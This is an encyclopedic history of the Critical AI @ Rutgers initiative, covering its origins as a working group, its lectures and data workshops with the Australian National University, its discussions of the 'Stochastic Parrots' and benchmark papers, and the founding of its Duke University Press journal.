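# Critical AI at Rutgers: how the interdisciplinary initiative was founded and developed

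## How the working group was formed, 2018 to 2021

Critical AI @ Rutgers is an initiative at Rutgers University in which humanities scholars study artificial intelligence with computer scientists, lawyers, artists and others. Lauren M. E. Goodlad, a professor of English and comparative literature who specialises in nineteenth-century British writing, chairs the steering committee that runs it. The initiative holds lectures and workshops, produces guidance for teachers and, since 2023, has edited a journal with Duke University Press. It started as a working group at the Center for Cultural Analysis (CCA), a Rutgers humanities centre that dates from 1986, according to *Center for Cultural Analysis*, the centre's entry in the directory of CHCI, an international consortium of humanities centres.

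The Center for Cultural Analysis' *Working Groups* describes groups of faculty and graduate students from different fields who meet regularly to discuss shared questions and plan events, with the centre as sponsor. Topics have ranged from secularism to sound studies, and a group on cooperation drew its members from seven Rutgers schools and divisions. Such a loosely arranged group can form gradually, without a founding meeting, and the Critical AI group seems to have done so.

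In an autumn 2023 interview, Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences' *Humanities professor leads interdisciplinary effort*, Goodlad explained that "critical" means doing research with enough judgement and discernment to pose relevant questions and pursue them rigorously. She added that it "does not necessarily mean negative or even skeptical". The initiative shares the word with critical AI studies, the wider academic field that examines AI's history, social effects, politics and claims. Some people in that field define it more narrowly than Goodlad does. Owen Leonard's *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape* (2024), a survey of American projects for the University of California, Santa Barbara, leaves out the AI institutes funded by the National Science Foundation because they ask how AI can serve society, not whether it can. Goodlad's definition would include them, since it describes how research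 is done and doesn't require a particular conclusion about AI.

Goodlad is nonetheless harsh about the industry. In *Putting Humanities in the Loop*, an August 2026 interview published by University of California Press, Goodlad called "AI" a marketing term for resource-intensive statistical models, but accepted that finding patterns in carefully curated data can help with climate science, radiology and new drugs. Much of the criticism concerns large language models, statistical models that learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text by predicting what comes next.

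Both interviewers asked why a Victorianist should study AI. Goodlad answered in 2023 that some of the statistical methods in today's systems are more than a century old, giving the example of linear regression and tracing it to Francis Galton, the cousin of Charles Darwin who coined the word "eugenics". (Fitting a line by least squares is older than Galton, who added the idea of regression towards the mean.) In 2026 Goodlad gave a broader answer, that the nineteenth century also had speculative bubbles, enclosures of common land and monopolies that legislatures eventually curbed.

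Goodlad had experience building this kind of organisation. From 2008 to 2014 she directed the Unit for Criticism and Interpretive Theory at the University of Illinois, where she oversaw faculty fellowships, a Mellon Foundation grant, several journal special issues and an essay collection with Duke. She moved to Rutgers in 2017, and by 2020 she sat on CCA's executive committee and often taught courses on literature and AI.

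### From Canberra to New Brunswick

Those career details, and most of what follows, come from the grant application in *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence*, a document from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency. Goodlad submitted the application to the NEH as project director around the end of 2020. It is the fullest account of the early years, but it was written to win money for a partnership between Rutgers and the Australian National University (ANU). It therefore presents events as leading rather neatly to that partnership, and may leave out efforts that led elsewhere.

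The working group's origins go back to *The Literary Interface*, a convention that four Australasian literary and language associations held jointly at ANU in Canberra from 4 to 7 July 2018. A listing by Australian Poetry includes Goodlad as a keynote speaker. Goodlad used the visit to look for common ground with Katherine Bode, a literary scholar at ANU whose work she already admired. Bode had used machine learning to find more than 20,000 literary works in digitised Australian newspapers, and had argued that scholars need to curate such archives carefully before computing anything from them. That interest in where data come from later became a main theme of the Rutgers group.

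Little is recorded about the next eighteen months. The application refers to Goodlad's "ongoing efforts to assemble the Critical AI working group" but gives no meetings, members or dates. The first event it connects with those efforts is "DH Futures", on 30 January 2020, for which Goodlad and CCA's director, the literary scholar Colin Jager, brought Bode to Rutgers. DH stands for digital humanities, the use of computing in humanities research. Bode spoke with Andrew Goldstone and Francesca Giannetti of Rutgers and Yohei Igarashi of the University of Connecticut.

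The event was only partly about AI. The poster from the Center for Cultural Analysis includes questions about the perils of failing to curate scholarly datasets and about what humanists can add to the understanding of "Big Data". Rutgers British Studies Center's *Events Calendar* (2020) lists a different title for the same room and hour, a talk by Bode called "Why You Can't Model Away Bias". That title is closer to the group's later argument that a technical repair will not remove a problem whose causes are social.

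Earlier that month, Goodlad and Bode had both spoken in Seattle at the convention of the Modern Language Association (MLA), the main North American body for scholars of literature and languages. According to the application, both were "struck by the misleading claims about human-level AI" that some participants conveyed in a panel there called "Being Human, Seeming Human".

The panellists' exact claims are hard to establish. The best-known report is *AI and the Humanities* (2020) by Wai Chee Dimock, then editor of the association's journal *PMLA*. Dimock recorded that four of the six speakers came from Microsoft and that they discussed GPT-2, an early large language model from the company OpenAI. They asked, playfully by Dimock's description, whether readers can always tell that an algorithm is the writer, and whether they should mind. The more alarming material in the column is Dimock's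 own addition. Dimock cited a Brookings Institution finding that workers with graduate degrees were almost four times as exposed to AI as those with only a high school education. Dimock then suggested that AI might "render educated human beings superfluous", but workers can be exposed to AI without being replaced by it.

Not everyone on the panel was enthusiastic, either. In *Becoming Human*, the last speaker, Kathleen Fitzpatrick, warned that "human-seeming" agents embody their makers' ideas of what a human is, and that the kind of intelligence engineers can model is not the same as humanity. So the complaint about the panel rests mainly on Goodlad and Bode's memories of it. Goodlad's complaint about the column can be checked, and it was reasonable.

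In a letter to the journal, *To the Editor* (2021), Goodlad thanked Dimock for opening the subject and asked how literary scholars were to judge a specialist presentation on AI. She wrote that terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning" lead people to think that the software reproduces a brain, when it works by mining huge quantities of data. Dimock had cited a newspaper piece in which a start-up promised screenplays "better than human writing" within five years, and Goodlad answered that GPT-2 was nowhere near that. She allowed that future programs might answer factual questions reliably or assemble something like an encyclopedia article from existing ones. Later models can do far more than that, so the letter is a poor guide to what the technology could become. Goodlad also asked whose interests are served when people treat a technology as inevitable, a question that does not depend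 on how good the models are.

Dimock replied in the same issue and largely agreed, adding that humanists "need to be at the table". Several sentences of the letter also appear, almost word for word, in the NEH application, so the disagreement with the MLA panel became part of the case for funding the group.

### 2018 or 2021

Sources give two founding dates for the working group. The Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences says it formed in 2018, while Leonard says it launched in 2021 with funding from CCA and the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science (RuCCS). Neither explains the date.

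The earlier date fits the meeting in Canberra or Goodlad's first approaches to colleagues at Rutgers. It appears in the introduction to an interview with Goodlad, who would know the date. But the interviewer wrote that sentence, and got CCA's name wrong in the same passage. The NEH application lists no group event at Rutgers before January 2020.

The later date fits the public launch. The initiative's website has had a page for its steering committee since 12 January 2021, and the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science announced reading groups for 22 January and 5 February and an "inaugural event series" from 12 February. But the committee dates from 2020 at the latest, because the application refers to those events as upcoming and already describes a steering committee chaired by Goodlad and a "recent partnership" between the two centres.

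According to the Center for Cultural Analysis (CCA), Critical AI began as a CCA working group and grew into an "established interdisciplinary initiative", but the centre doesn't give a year for either stage. Both dates could be right if people began assembling the working group in or after 2018 and the initiative appeared, with a public programme, in 2021. The centre's archive of past working groups doesn't list Critical AI, so it can't be used to date the first stage.

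### Two centres and one committee

Goodlad could have kept the group inside the English department or CCA. Pairing CCA, a humanities centre, with RuCCS, a centre for the study of mind, was a less obvious choice. The application does not explicitly explain it, but lists what each centre had to offer. CCA had long experience of bringing disciplines together and close ties to the departments of English, history and philosophy. RuCCS had researchers who work on cognition. Its executive director, Sara Pixley, had a background in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, and its faculty director, John McGann, was a neuroscientist. Brian McLaughlin, a former director, was a philosopher of mind with an interest in the ethical use of robots.

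The pairing most likely followed from Goodlad's argument. If the public misreads AI because its vocabulary suggests a brain, a group that wants to correct the error needs people who study brains and minds, because literary scholars lack authority on that subject. There was also a personal link, since Jager writes on cognitive science and theories of consciousness as well as Romantic literature. The two centres were not quite equal partners. RuCCS presented the project in 2021 as a joint collaboration, but the current homepage of Critical AI @ Rutgers places it at CCA and lists RuCCS as an affiliate.

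Other parts of the university took part through individual members. The application lists the schools of communication, planning and the arts, the computer science department, and DIMACS, a centre for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science. The school of the arts housed an Art and Artificial Intelligence Lab.

Goodlad contrasted this arrangement with what she took to be the usual one. According to the application, when AI research claims to be interdisciplinary, a group of technologists has often just added "a token philosopher, anthropologist, or literary critic" to its team. The newcomer provides guardrails so that the team can call the result ethical or human-centred, while the technical work goes on much as before. Goodlad objected that many of the central problems in AI are humanities problems from the start, so a humanist who joins after the system has been designed comes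 too late to help with them. These problems include how to choose and prepare the texts a model learns from, changes in the meanings of words over time, and racism and misogyny that are in the data before any engineer works with it.

The application's main example fits this objection badly. Goodlad pointed to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, where the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was co-director and worked with "several humanists". But the other director, John Etchemendy, was a philosopher, as Dimock had noted, and the faculty included historians, anthropologists, musicologists and professors of English, which was more than a token presence. Goodlad's main complaint was about the institute's purpose and who set the questions, which the number of humanists there could not settle. Li, while at Google, had explained "democratizing AI" in terms of products for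 businesses and feedback from customers, and Goodlad thought that humanists in such a setting became supporting players in a story about innovation and profit.

Other humanists have since voiced a related worry, that technologists will use humanities scholarship without involving the scholars at all. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) closes with a call to resist the "extraction of humanities research by computer science and related fields".

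### Who sat on the committee

If the founders wanted a balanced group, they had to avoid both a technical team with one humanist and a humanities group with one engineer. The membership lists give some idea of how well they succeeded.

The earliest names appear in the NEH application, which describes Goodlad as working closely with Pixley, McLaughlin and Jager, as well as the artist Atif Akin, the philosopher Alex Guerrero and the computer scientists Matthew Stone and David Pennock. It then lists McGann, the urban planner Clinton Andrews, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, the medical anthropologist Omar Dewachi and the historian Jamie Pietruska as "other members" of the steering committee, which implies that the first seven were members too. However, these are people Goodlad expected at the coming workshops, so the full committee may have been larger.

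A 2024–25 copy of Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Steering Committee* lists fifteen members besides the chair and the ex officio members (the directors of the two centres and the project manager). The current version, *Steering Committee* (2021), which the initiative last changed in March 2026, lists seventeen. The table leaves out the chair and the ex officio posts, and for 2020 it also leaves out Jager and McGann so that the columns match.

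| Field | Late 2020 | 2024–25 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Social sciences, law, education and planning | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Computing and engineering | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cognitive science and neuroscience | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 17 |

The sorting is rough, since Andrews trained as an engineer as well as a planner, and Susanna Schellenberg, whom the table counts with the humanities, holds a post in both philosophy and cognitive science. Still, most of the growth after 2020 came from the social sciences and the professional schools, with members from law, communication and education. Only one person came from computing, the electrical engineer Anand Sarwate. He is not named in the application, so it is unclear when he joined. Eight of the fifteen members in 2024–25 are named in it, and they have the best claim to be called early members.

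In 2024–25, the fifteen included three philosophers and three people from computing, but no literary scholars. The chair was a literary scholar, however, as was Jager, who held one of the ex officio seats. This gave literature considerable influence, though not a majority. The few technical members were senior people; in 2020, Stone chaired the computer science department and Pennock directed DIMACS. Stone also contributed to the work, later editing a two-part special issue on language models with Goodlad.

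## The first lectures and the workshops with the Australian National University, 2021 to 2022

The group's public programme began on 12 February 2021 with an online lecture, "AI and Social Control", by Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University. Whittaker had worked at Google for more than ten years and had helped lead labour organising there. In the abstract, posted by the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science, Whittaker argued that AI technologies enforce categories that exclude whatever does not fit, and that movements for justice therefore had to go beyond corporate-sponsored "ethics" and adopt "more militant tactics". Goodlad ended the letter *To the Editor* by naming Whittaker among the people the MLA might invite next.

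Four more events followed, all on Fridays, up to 26 March. For the panel on 19 February, the law professor Michele Gilman announced a talk on automated decisions that keep poor people out of jobs, schools and housing and leave them little legal recourse. Katina Michael, who studies technology and society, asked whether the dream of automation distracts from more urgent needs. The business ethicist Tae Wan Kim used Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* to ask what a good AI system would be. On 5 March the anthropologist Dwaipayan Banerjee spoke on decolonising computing, and Safiya Noble spoke on what librarians and museum curators can do about discrimination in data. Lily Hu, then a doctoral student in applied mathematics and philosophy, rejected the choice between calling algorithms "objective" and "political", because theory, evidence and politics all go into making them.

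Between the panels, the philosopher Alex Guerrero and the computer scientist Matthew Stone interviewed Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist who builds language software for African languages. The suggested reading was Mhlambi's case for basing AI governance on ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people are understood through their relations with others. The last guest was the artist Mimi Onuoha, whose work is about the people and things left out of datasets.

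Each event had a moderator from a different part of Rutgers: David Pennock of DIMACS, Ellen Goodman of the law school, Mukti Mangharam of the English department, Britt Paris of the School of Communication and Information, and Mindy Seu of art and design. The series closed with small-group discussions "in anticipation of a white paper".

### From black box to unboxing

According to Leonard, the NEH awarded Goodlad $24,970 for the next stage, Unboxing AI, covering October 2021 to September 2022. Rutgers Global, the university's international office, added an unstated amount. Bode and the artist Baden Pailthorpe led the project at ANU, and Goodlad led it at Rutgers.

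Goodlad and Bode chose the title in response to a common metaphor. Critics often call an AI system a black box because nobody can see how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. In the NEH application, Goodlad accepted that the metaphor was "useful to a point" but objected to the remedy that follows from it, a technical fix that lets people see inside. Developers offer "explainable" software as that fix, but a company can supply it while still keeping its algorithm secret and collecting data through surveillance. The public also learns to expect that an explainable system will be an ethical one.

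HireVue, a company that sells software for job interviews, is one of Goodlad's own examples, though the application uses it to make a different point. The company had assessed videos of more than a million applicants and claimed to measure "employability" from facial movements, tone of voice and mannerisms. It announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. Even if HireVue had explained exactly which movements raised a candidate's score, the candidate would still not know whether those movements had anything to do with the job, because no account of the software could show that.

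To "unbox" AI, then, is to ask about the algorithm and everything around it, including who collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what those workers were paid, which companies profit, what say the public has, and how the computing affects the environment. Goodlad wanted researchers to start from social justice and environmental sustainability and design from there, which the application calls a different kind of "reverse engineering".

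The argument is sound within its limits, but it understates the value of explanation. Someone who has lost a job or a loan because of an algorithm's decision needs to know the reasons in order to appeal, whatever else is wrong with the system. The wider definition also has no obvious limit. If AI consists of "humans, machines, and their shared environments", almost any subject qualifies, but a workshop has to leave something out.

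The organisers concentrated on data. The application had proposed eight themes, including law, histories, race and justice, and "ecosystems and complexity". The meetings covered several of these in relation to data, but none was mainly about the environment, although it was part of the case for unboxing.

### Thirteen meetings about data

The application promised two workshops of eight weekly meetings each, with a discussion of readings before each guest's presentation so that participants would be prepared. Instead, there were six meetings on "Ethics of Data Curation" and seven on "Data Ontologies", held at irregular intervals, and discussions and presentations did not strictly alternate.

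| Date | Subject | Facilitators or guests | Reading or work discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2021 | Stochastic parrots | Katherine Bode, Matthew Stone | "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" |
| 14 Oct | Data journalism | Meredith Broussard | *Artificial Unintelligence* |
| 28 Oct | Big data | Ella Barclay, Britt Paris | *Data Feminism*; a history of machine learning datasets |
| 11 Nov | Data relationalities | Salomé Viljoen | "Data as Property?" |
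| 2 Dec | Data justice | Sasha Costanza-Chock | *Design Justice* |
| 16 Dec | Image datasets | Katrina Sluis, Nicolas Malevé | Essays by both guests |
| 10 Feb 2022 | Market ontologies | Lauren Goodlad, Caroline Schuster | "Reward is Enough"; "Seeing Like a Market" |
| 10 Mar | Ontologies of judgement | Katherine Bode, Christopher Newfield, Mark Sammons | Brian Cantwell Smith, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* |
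| 24 Mar | Benchmarks | Emily Bender | "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" |
| 21 Apr | Indigenous ontologies | Genevieve Bell, Adam Goodes, Angie Abdilla, Baden Pailthorpe | The Tracker Data Project |
| 28 Apr | Datafied ontologies | Gavin Smith, Lori Moon | *Ghost Work*; an essay on personal data |
| 5 May | The ontological limits of code | Paola Ricaurte Quijano, Sean Silver | *Cloud Ethics*; "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" |
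| 12 May | Adventures in scrapism | Tega Brain, Sam Lavigne | The guests' art from scraped web data |

The sociologist Aris Komporozos-Athanasiou also gave a book talk on 4 March 2022. A heading in Critical AI's *Archived Events* (2021) mistakenly dates the whole second series to 2021. The series began in February 2022 according to the page's introduction, and the weekdays fit only that year.

Six of the thirteen meetings were discussions of readings, each with at least two facilitators, usually from different fields. The first three pairs each had one person from Rutgers and one from ANU: Bode with Stone, the digital artist Barclay with Paris, and Goodlad with the anthropologist Schuster. Three of the six discussions had a facilitator who worked on computing or language technology.

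Almost every meeting began at 5.30 on a Thursday afternoon in New Jersey, which was 7.30, 8.30 or 9.30 on Friday morning in Canberra, depending on daylight saving time in each place. Registration was free and open to anyone until places ran out. People who missed a meeting could watch a recording and read a post about it on the initiative's blog. Nidhi Salian, a Rutgers undergraduate, wrote the post on Broussard's talk, and students and scholars elsewhere wrote others. People who had organised or chaired the events wrote four of the fourteen posts, counting the one on the book talk.

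The December session with Costanza-Chock introduced design justice, an idea that the initiative later took up. It holds that the communities a technology affects should help design it and lead the work. Critical AI's flyer listed two chapters of Costanza-Chock's book as the reading. One is called "Nothing About Us Without Us", a slogan of the disability rights movement. The other opens at an airport, where the operator of a body scanner has to press a button for male or female. The machine then compares each body with one of two standard shapes, and it flags Costanza-Chock, who is trans and nonbinary. More accurate scanning would not help, because the fault is in the choice of two shapes, and people who had experienced the problem would have objected to that choice early. Design justice is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which affects so many communities that it is unclear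 which of them should lead.

The scanner also helps explain the title of the second series. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, while in computing, an ontology is an encoded description of the kinds of thing a system recognises and how they relate. The scanner's ontology, in the computing sense, contains two kinds of body, and for the traveller in the queue this becomes a claim about which kinds of body exist. In her application, Goodlad proposed a "critical ontology" that keeps the two senses together, arguing that every method of making knowledge helps to form the things it studies.

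Goodes, Abdilla and Pailthorpe's installation drew on tracking data from Goodes's career as an Australian rules footballer. Clubs collect such data to measure athletes' performance, but the artists used it for a work whose title means "Our Family Tree".

### The "Stochastic Parrots" discussion

At the first workshop meeting, on 7 October 2021, Bode and Stone led a discussion of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an already famous paper in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Timnit Gebru had left Google in a dispute over the paper, and Bender's list of press coverage (University of Washington, *Stochastic Parrots*) includes a headline about the paper that "forced" her out.

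Bender and her co-authors argued that a language model learns only to predict text. It has no access to what the words refer to or to anything a speaker might want to do with them, so any meaning in the output comes from the reader. They called it a parrot for this reason, and "stochastic" because it draws on probabilities. Its fluent text misleads people into trusting a system that has understood nothing. A larger collection of web text doesn't bring in a wider range of views, because some groups post far more than others. Training also uses a great deal of money and energy. Bender and her co-authors recommended weighing both first, and putting resources into curating and documenting datasets "rather than ingesting everything on the web".

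Bode had made much the same case about newspaper archives, and now people who had worked inside the technology industry were making a version of it. Stone knew how to build language systems, and the application describes Stone's speciality as the design of "meaningful" AI. Bode and Stone could therefore address both halves of the paper, on data and on meaning, each from their own field.

The further reading that Critical AI recommended for the session was mostly technical, and it complicates the advice to curate. Developers select texts despite the reasonable objections that a model should learn language as people use it and that selection imposes the selector's taste. Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a huge web collection whose makers had removed pages containing words on a blocklist, and found that the filter had taken out a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. Johannes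 Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found that making a model less toxic also made it worse at handling the dialects of marginalised groups and texts about them. The open question is therefore who chooses and by what standard, and humanities scholars have long experience of that question with archives and literary canons.

However, participants had the paper's main conclusions before the discussion began, so the session was not a neutral hearing. Goodlad had already used the paper against the hype around GPT-3 in the letter to *PMLA*, which also appears as *AI and the Human*. The workshop programme had also described the belief that GPT-3 understands language as "mistaken" and the haste to make such models the foundation of all future AI as "misguided".

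The same month, Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities held *Machine Predictions and Synthetic Text* (2021), an event designed to include more disagreement. It brought two of the paper's authors together with three digital humanities scholars, including Ted Underwood, who later set out a more hopeful view in Startwords' *Mapping Latent Spaces*. Underwood credited the paper with starting a necessary discussion, but doubted that all meaning comes down to what one person intends to communicate to another. Historians often find meaning in patterns across a whole culture that no individual intended, and a model of a million texts might capture some of those patterns. This is a serious reply to the parrot argument because Underwood accepts that a model intends nothing, but denies that this settles whether its text has meaning.

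### Emily Bender on benchmarks

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, spoke in the second series on 24 March 2022, and Stone moderated. She presented *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper by Raji, Bender and colleagues about how researchers measure progress in AI.

A benchmark is one or more datasets with a way of scoring how well a system performs a task on them. Researchers publish their scores and compete for the highest. The paper criticises the field for treating a few popular benchmarks as measures of general ability, when each covers a limited task with data that somebody designed. A top score shows that a system does well on that task with those data, but the test can't support a claim of progress towards human-like intelligence. Psychologists call this a failure of construct validity, which means that a test does not measure what it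 is supposed to measure.

The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book. Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world, walks through rooms of oddly assorted objects, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Bender told TechTalks (*Why we must rethink AI benchmarks*, 2021) that the book came to mind at an early meeting about the paper, and that Deborah Raji in particular "ran with it".

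Meredith Martin, a scholar of poetry who directs Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, wrote the response for the initiative's blog. According to Martin's *AI off the Rails* (2022), Bender criticised the field for rewarding quick gains in scores over slow, careful research. Bender wanted people who know the subject to choose narrower benchmarks suited to a particular question. The paper takes an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. For years, researchers had reported how accurately their programs classified irises and mushrooms, which they chose because the datasets were available, but the results had no effect on botany or mycology.

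A test does not have to contain everything. A school examination only samples a subject, and a good mark still tells us something about the rest. But according to Martin's response, a sample supports a general conclusion only if someone has drawn it from a known whole by a known method, and nobody assembled the text and images of the internet that way. This does not show that general ability can't be measured, since better tests could sample tasks properly from the work people want done.

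The mix of disciplines showed in the talk. Bender gave prominence to the history of the word "benchmark", which the paper had left to an appendix, and Martin recognised this as a humanist's way of working. Martin added an example from literary history. An eighteenth-century ballad printed on a single sheet and a rock band's slow love song have little in common, but both are called ballads because a genre is a category that people make and change by using it. Dataset labels are categories of the same kind, and counting examples does not show when a label's meaning has changed.

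Some of the response is less persuasive. Martin proposed that results in machine learning are "meaningless" unless they help answer a question that someone outside the field cares about. By that rule, much basic research would be meaningless until an outsider found a use for it. Martin also thought it unlikely that a machine good at chess would solve a different kind of puzzle, and still less likely that it would write a poem. Single systems now solve many kinds of problems and write poems, although this does not affect the argument about what a score on one benchmark can prove.

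Martin was most troubled that the critics had no common language. Linguists, literary scholars and social scientists could each protest in their own field, but they had no shared account of what a dataset is, and so could not reply jointly to the industry. The editors of Startwords had a similar worry, writing that discussion between the humanities and computer science "can feel insurmountable". A year of interdisciplinary meetings had evidently not removed the difficulty for at least one well-informed participant.

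Technical researchers still cite the benchmark paper, as in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). But Raji, Bender and colleagues published the benchmark paper four months before the Rutgers talk, so such citations are not evidence that the workshop changed anyone's research.

### What the format could and could not do

The NEH award would have provided less than $2,000 for each of the thirteen meetings, even if all of it had been spent on them. The meetings also used Rutgers Global money and the organisers' salaried time, so the full cost was higher. Flying the same people between New Jersey and Canberra would have used up the grant very quickly. Video calls also let the organisers invite people from Mexico, London and Seattle, and let guests return. Mhlambi came back in December 2021 to help interview Costanza-Chock, and Gilman came back to introduce Viljoen.

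The initiative also kept fuller records of its meetings than most critical AI projects do. Its archive links to a video and a written account of every workshop meeting, although the video link for Broussard's talk no longer works. Leonard complains that other projects tend to list their events in advance and never report what happened at them.

The archive has no attendance figures, so it is unknown how many people came or how many of them worked in computing. Martin wrote that the workshops and a related Princeton series had reached "large audiences", but gave no numbers. The Social Science Research Council's Just Tech programme advertised the first meeting in *The Ethics of Data Curation*, so word had spread beyond the two universities.

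In the application, Goodlad had promised "rigorous open-mindedness" and meetings that brought leading technologists and humanists together. Some technologists took part. Stone, Sammons and Moon led discussions, the engineer Anand Sarwate joined the interview with Costanza-Chock, and Bender is a computational linguist. But most of the invited speakers, from Whittaker onwards, were already known as critics of the industry or its methods, and the organisers billed nobody to defend building ever larger models.

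The opposing case came mainly from the readings. For the "Market Ontologies" meeting, Goodlad and Schuster assigned "Reward is Enough", in which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that learning to maximise reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. Still, the discussions seem to have ended in broad agreement. Martin recalled that after Bender's talk, as at Princeton the previous autumn, "everyone seemed to agree" that large language models were doing more harm than good. By Martin's own account, though, Underwood had been excited about the models at Princeton, so the agreement there was less complete than it seemed.

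## How the workshops led to a journal in 2023

Goodlad and Bode wanted the workshops to produce a publication as well as discussion. In the successful grant application, which the National Endowment for the Humanities has since posted, Goodlad promised a written plan by August 2022 for "Unboxing AI", a special issue of a peer-reviewed journal. The plan would include an abstract and a table of contents. She and Bode would edit the issue together and have its contents ready for peer review within another six months, by about the end of February 2023. Goodlad wrote that the plan "may also project" a conference, courses for students at both universities and a white paper.

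The workshop format came partly from literary theory journals such as *New Literary History*, whose special-issue editors "invite select scholars to discuss and refine ideas". Contributors to an ordinary special issue often write separately and first see one another's essays in print. If they have already argued over the same readings, they can answer each other and drop weak ideas early. The Rutgers workshops were looser, since anyone could register and most participants would never write for the issue. A group that reads together can also come to share mistakes, and these meetings tended to end in agreement about large language models, so outside peer reviewers were important for catching errors the group had missed.

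### A journal already in preparation

The plan for a journal is older than the workshops. When Goodlad applied for the grant, around the end of 2020, she and Colin Jager, the director of CCA, were already "working with Duke University Press on a new journal devoted to AI-related subjects". Bode had agreed to be its associate editor for digital humanities. Goodlad described this journal to the National Endowment for the Humanities as "one among several possible venues" for the special issue. The workshops supplied much of the journal's first issue and probably many of its editors.

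Neither Duke nor Rutgers gives a date for Duke's agreement to publish the journal, but the two sides were in contact by late 2020 and the first issue came out in 2023. Goodlad did not explain in the application why she and Jager wanted their own journal. She called AI "a field of study that is just beginning to coalesce", and they may have wanted to give that field somewhere to publish beyond a single special issue of another journal. The choice of press is easier to understand, since Goodlad had published with Duke while at Illinois and was co-editing a special issue of *MLQ*, a literary journal that Duke publishes.

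It is also unclear who founded the journal with Goodlad. Its page at Duke University Press lists Goodlad as "Editor in Chief and Cofounder", and Jaimey Fisher uses the same description in *Introduction*, which opens a University of California series of essays on AI. Neither names another founder. Jager is the most likely, because he dealt with Duke alongside Goodlad, though he is not on the journal's current list of editors. Bode is another possibility.

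### The first issue, "Data Worlds"

The first issue was a double issue, volume 1, numbers 1 and 2. It came out in October 2023, according to *Biases in AI*, a University College Dublin web page, and the library of City Tech, a college in New York. That was about seven months after the contents were due to be ready for peer review, so the editors may have kept fairly close to their timetable.

By then "Unboxing AI" had become "Data Worlds". The new title suited workshops that had concentrated on data, and it recalls the invitation to the second series, in which Critical AI promised speakers on data and its relationship to "knowledge, world-building, and the nature of being".

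In its notice of the issue, the English department at Rutgers University named Bode and Goodlad as the editors and said they had written an introductory essay. It also highlighted an essay by Christopher Newfield, a manifesto by the artist Sam Lavigne, an interview with Sasha Costanza-Chock and three review essays. Newfield, Lavigne and Costanza-Chock had all taken part in the workshops.

The interview is probably an edited version of the December 2021 session on data justice, which was also an interview. Mhlambi, Sarwate and Kate Henne, who studies regulation, asked the questions at that session. Their mix of fields fits the department's description of the published interview as "multidisciplinary". Kristin Rose, a former Rutgers graduate student, edited the published version.

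Newfield had helped lead the discussion of Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* and then reviewed the book for the initiative's blog. Smith distinguishes reckoning, the calculation that computers do well, from judgement, which requires a commitment to getting the world right. In his essay for the journal, Newfield calls for "epistemic equality", meaning roughly that technical fields should not outrank others as sources of knowledge. Goodlad had made a practical version of this demand in the grant application, where she objected to research teams that add one token humanist.

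Lavigne's manifesto is about "scrapism", the use of web scraping (automated bulk copying from websites) for art and criticism. AI companies gather training data in the same way, and Goodlad has criticised them for doing so without consent, payment or credit. The journal's editors could publish the manifesto without contradicting that criticism only if they object to who scrapes, on what scale and for whose profit, since an objection to all copying without permission would also apply to some of the artists.

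The published article most closely linked to a workshop reading is *Thick Description for Critical AI* (Schuster and Schuster, 2023). Caroline Schuster, the anthropologist who led the "Market Ontologies" session with Goodlad, wrote it with Kristen Schuster of the University of Southampton. One of the readings for that session was "Seeing Like a Market", in which Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy explain how companies extract value from the data they collect. Schuster and Schuster accept much of this critique but object to its metaphor of sight. They argue that describing a market as seeing everything and turning what it sees into profit makes the process look inevitable, which is also the impression start-ups hope to give investors.

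Schuster and Schuster's remedy is thick description, the anthropologist's practice of recording what people do in enough detail and context to show what it means to them. They add attention to bodies, materials and senses other than sight. A close account of a company can reveal where the supposedly smooth path from data to income breaks down, but not how often that happens. It therefore works best as a supplement to Fourcade and Healy's larger account, which is how the article presents it. Someone discussed a text with colleagues from other fields and then published a considered reply to it, which is what the *New Literary History* model was supposed to achieve.

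The literary scholars Heather Love and Seth Perlow and the anthropologist France Winddance Twine, who wrote the review essays, do not appear in the workshop programme. Neither does Kristen Schuster, another contributor.

### Writing for several fields at once

The journal comes out twice a year. Like the initiative, it is based at CCA and affiliated with RuCCS. Its page at Duke University Press lists partners ranging from technologists, economists and health professionals to community organisers, legislators and entrepreneurs. The editors want every article to be "legible" to scholars in any discipline and to interested readers outside universities.

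The editors' rules for authors follow from this. Authors should use few specialist terms and define the ones they need. Because "AI" covers so many things, they should discuss a particular technology in a particular use, and they may put "AI" in quotation marks. They should sketch how a system works and refer readers elsewhere for the details, so that regular readers don't have to reread an explanation of machine learning in every issue. The editors accept essays of up to 8,000 words, but also welcome "thinkpieces" of about 3,000 words, a more realistic length for someone whose job doesn't reward humanities essays. They reject work that generative AI has substantially written, and require authors to disclose any use of it. Critical AI (2026) also invited work from outside the academy in a call for one of the journal's special series.

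The editors ask for a "humanities format with a minimum of sectioning", which works against their other rules. They recommend as an example an article on machine vision by Nicolas Malevé and Katrina Sluis, who had spoken at the workshop on image datasets. Computer scientists usually divide a paper into methods, results and discussion, so that a reader can find and check one part of it. Continuous prose suits an extended argument and may be easier for a general reader, but a technologist who wants to write for the journal has to learn another field's way of writing, while a literary scholar can carry on much as before.

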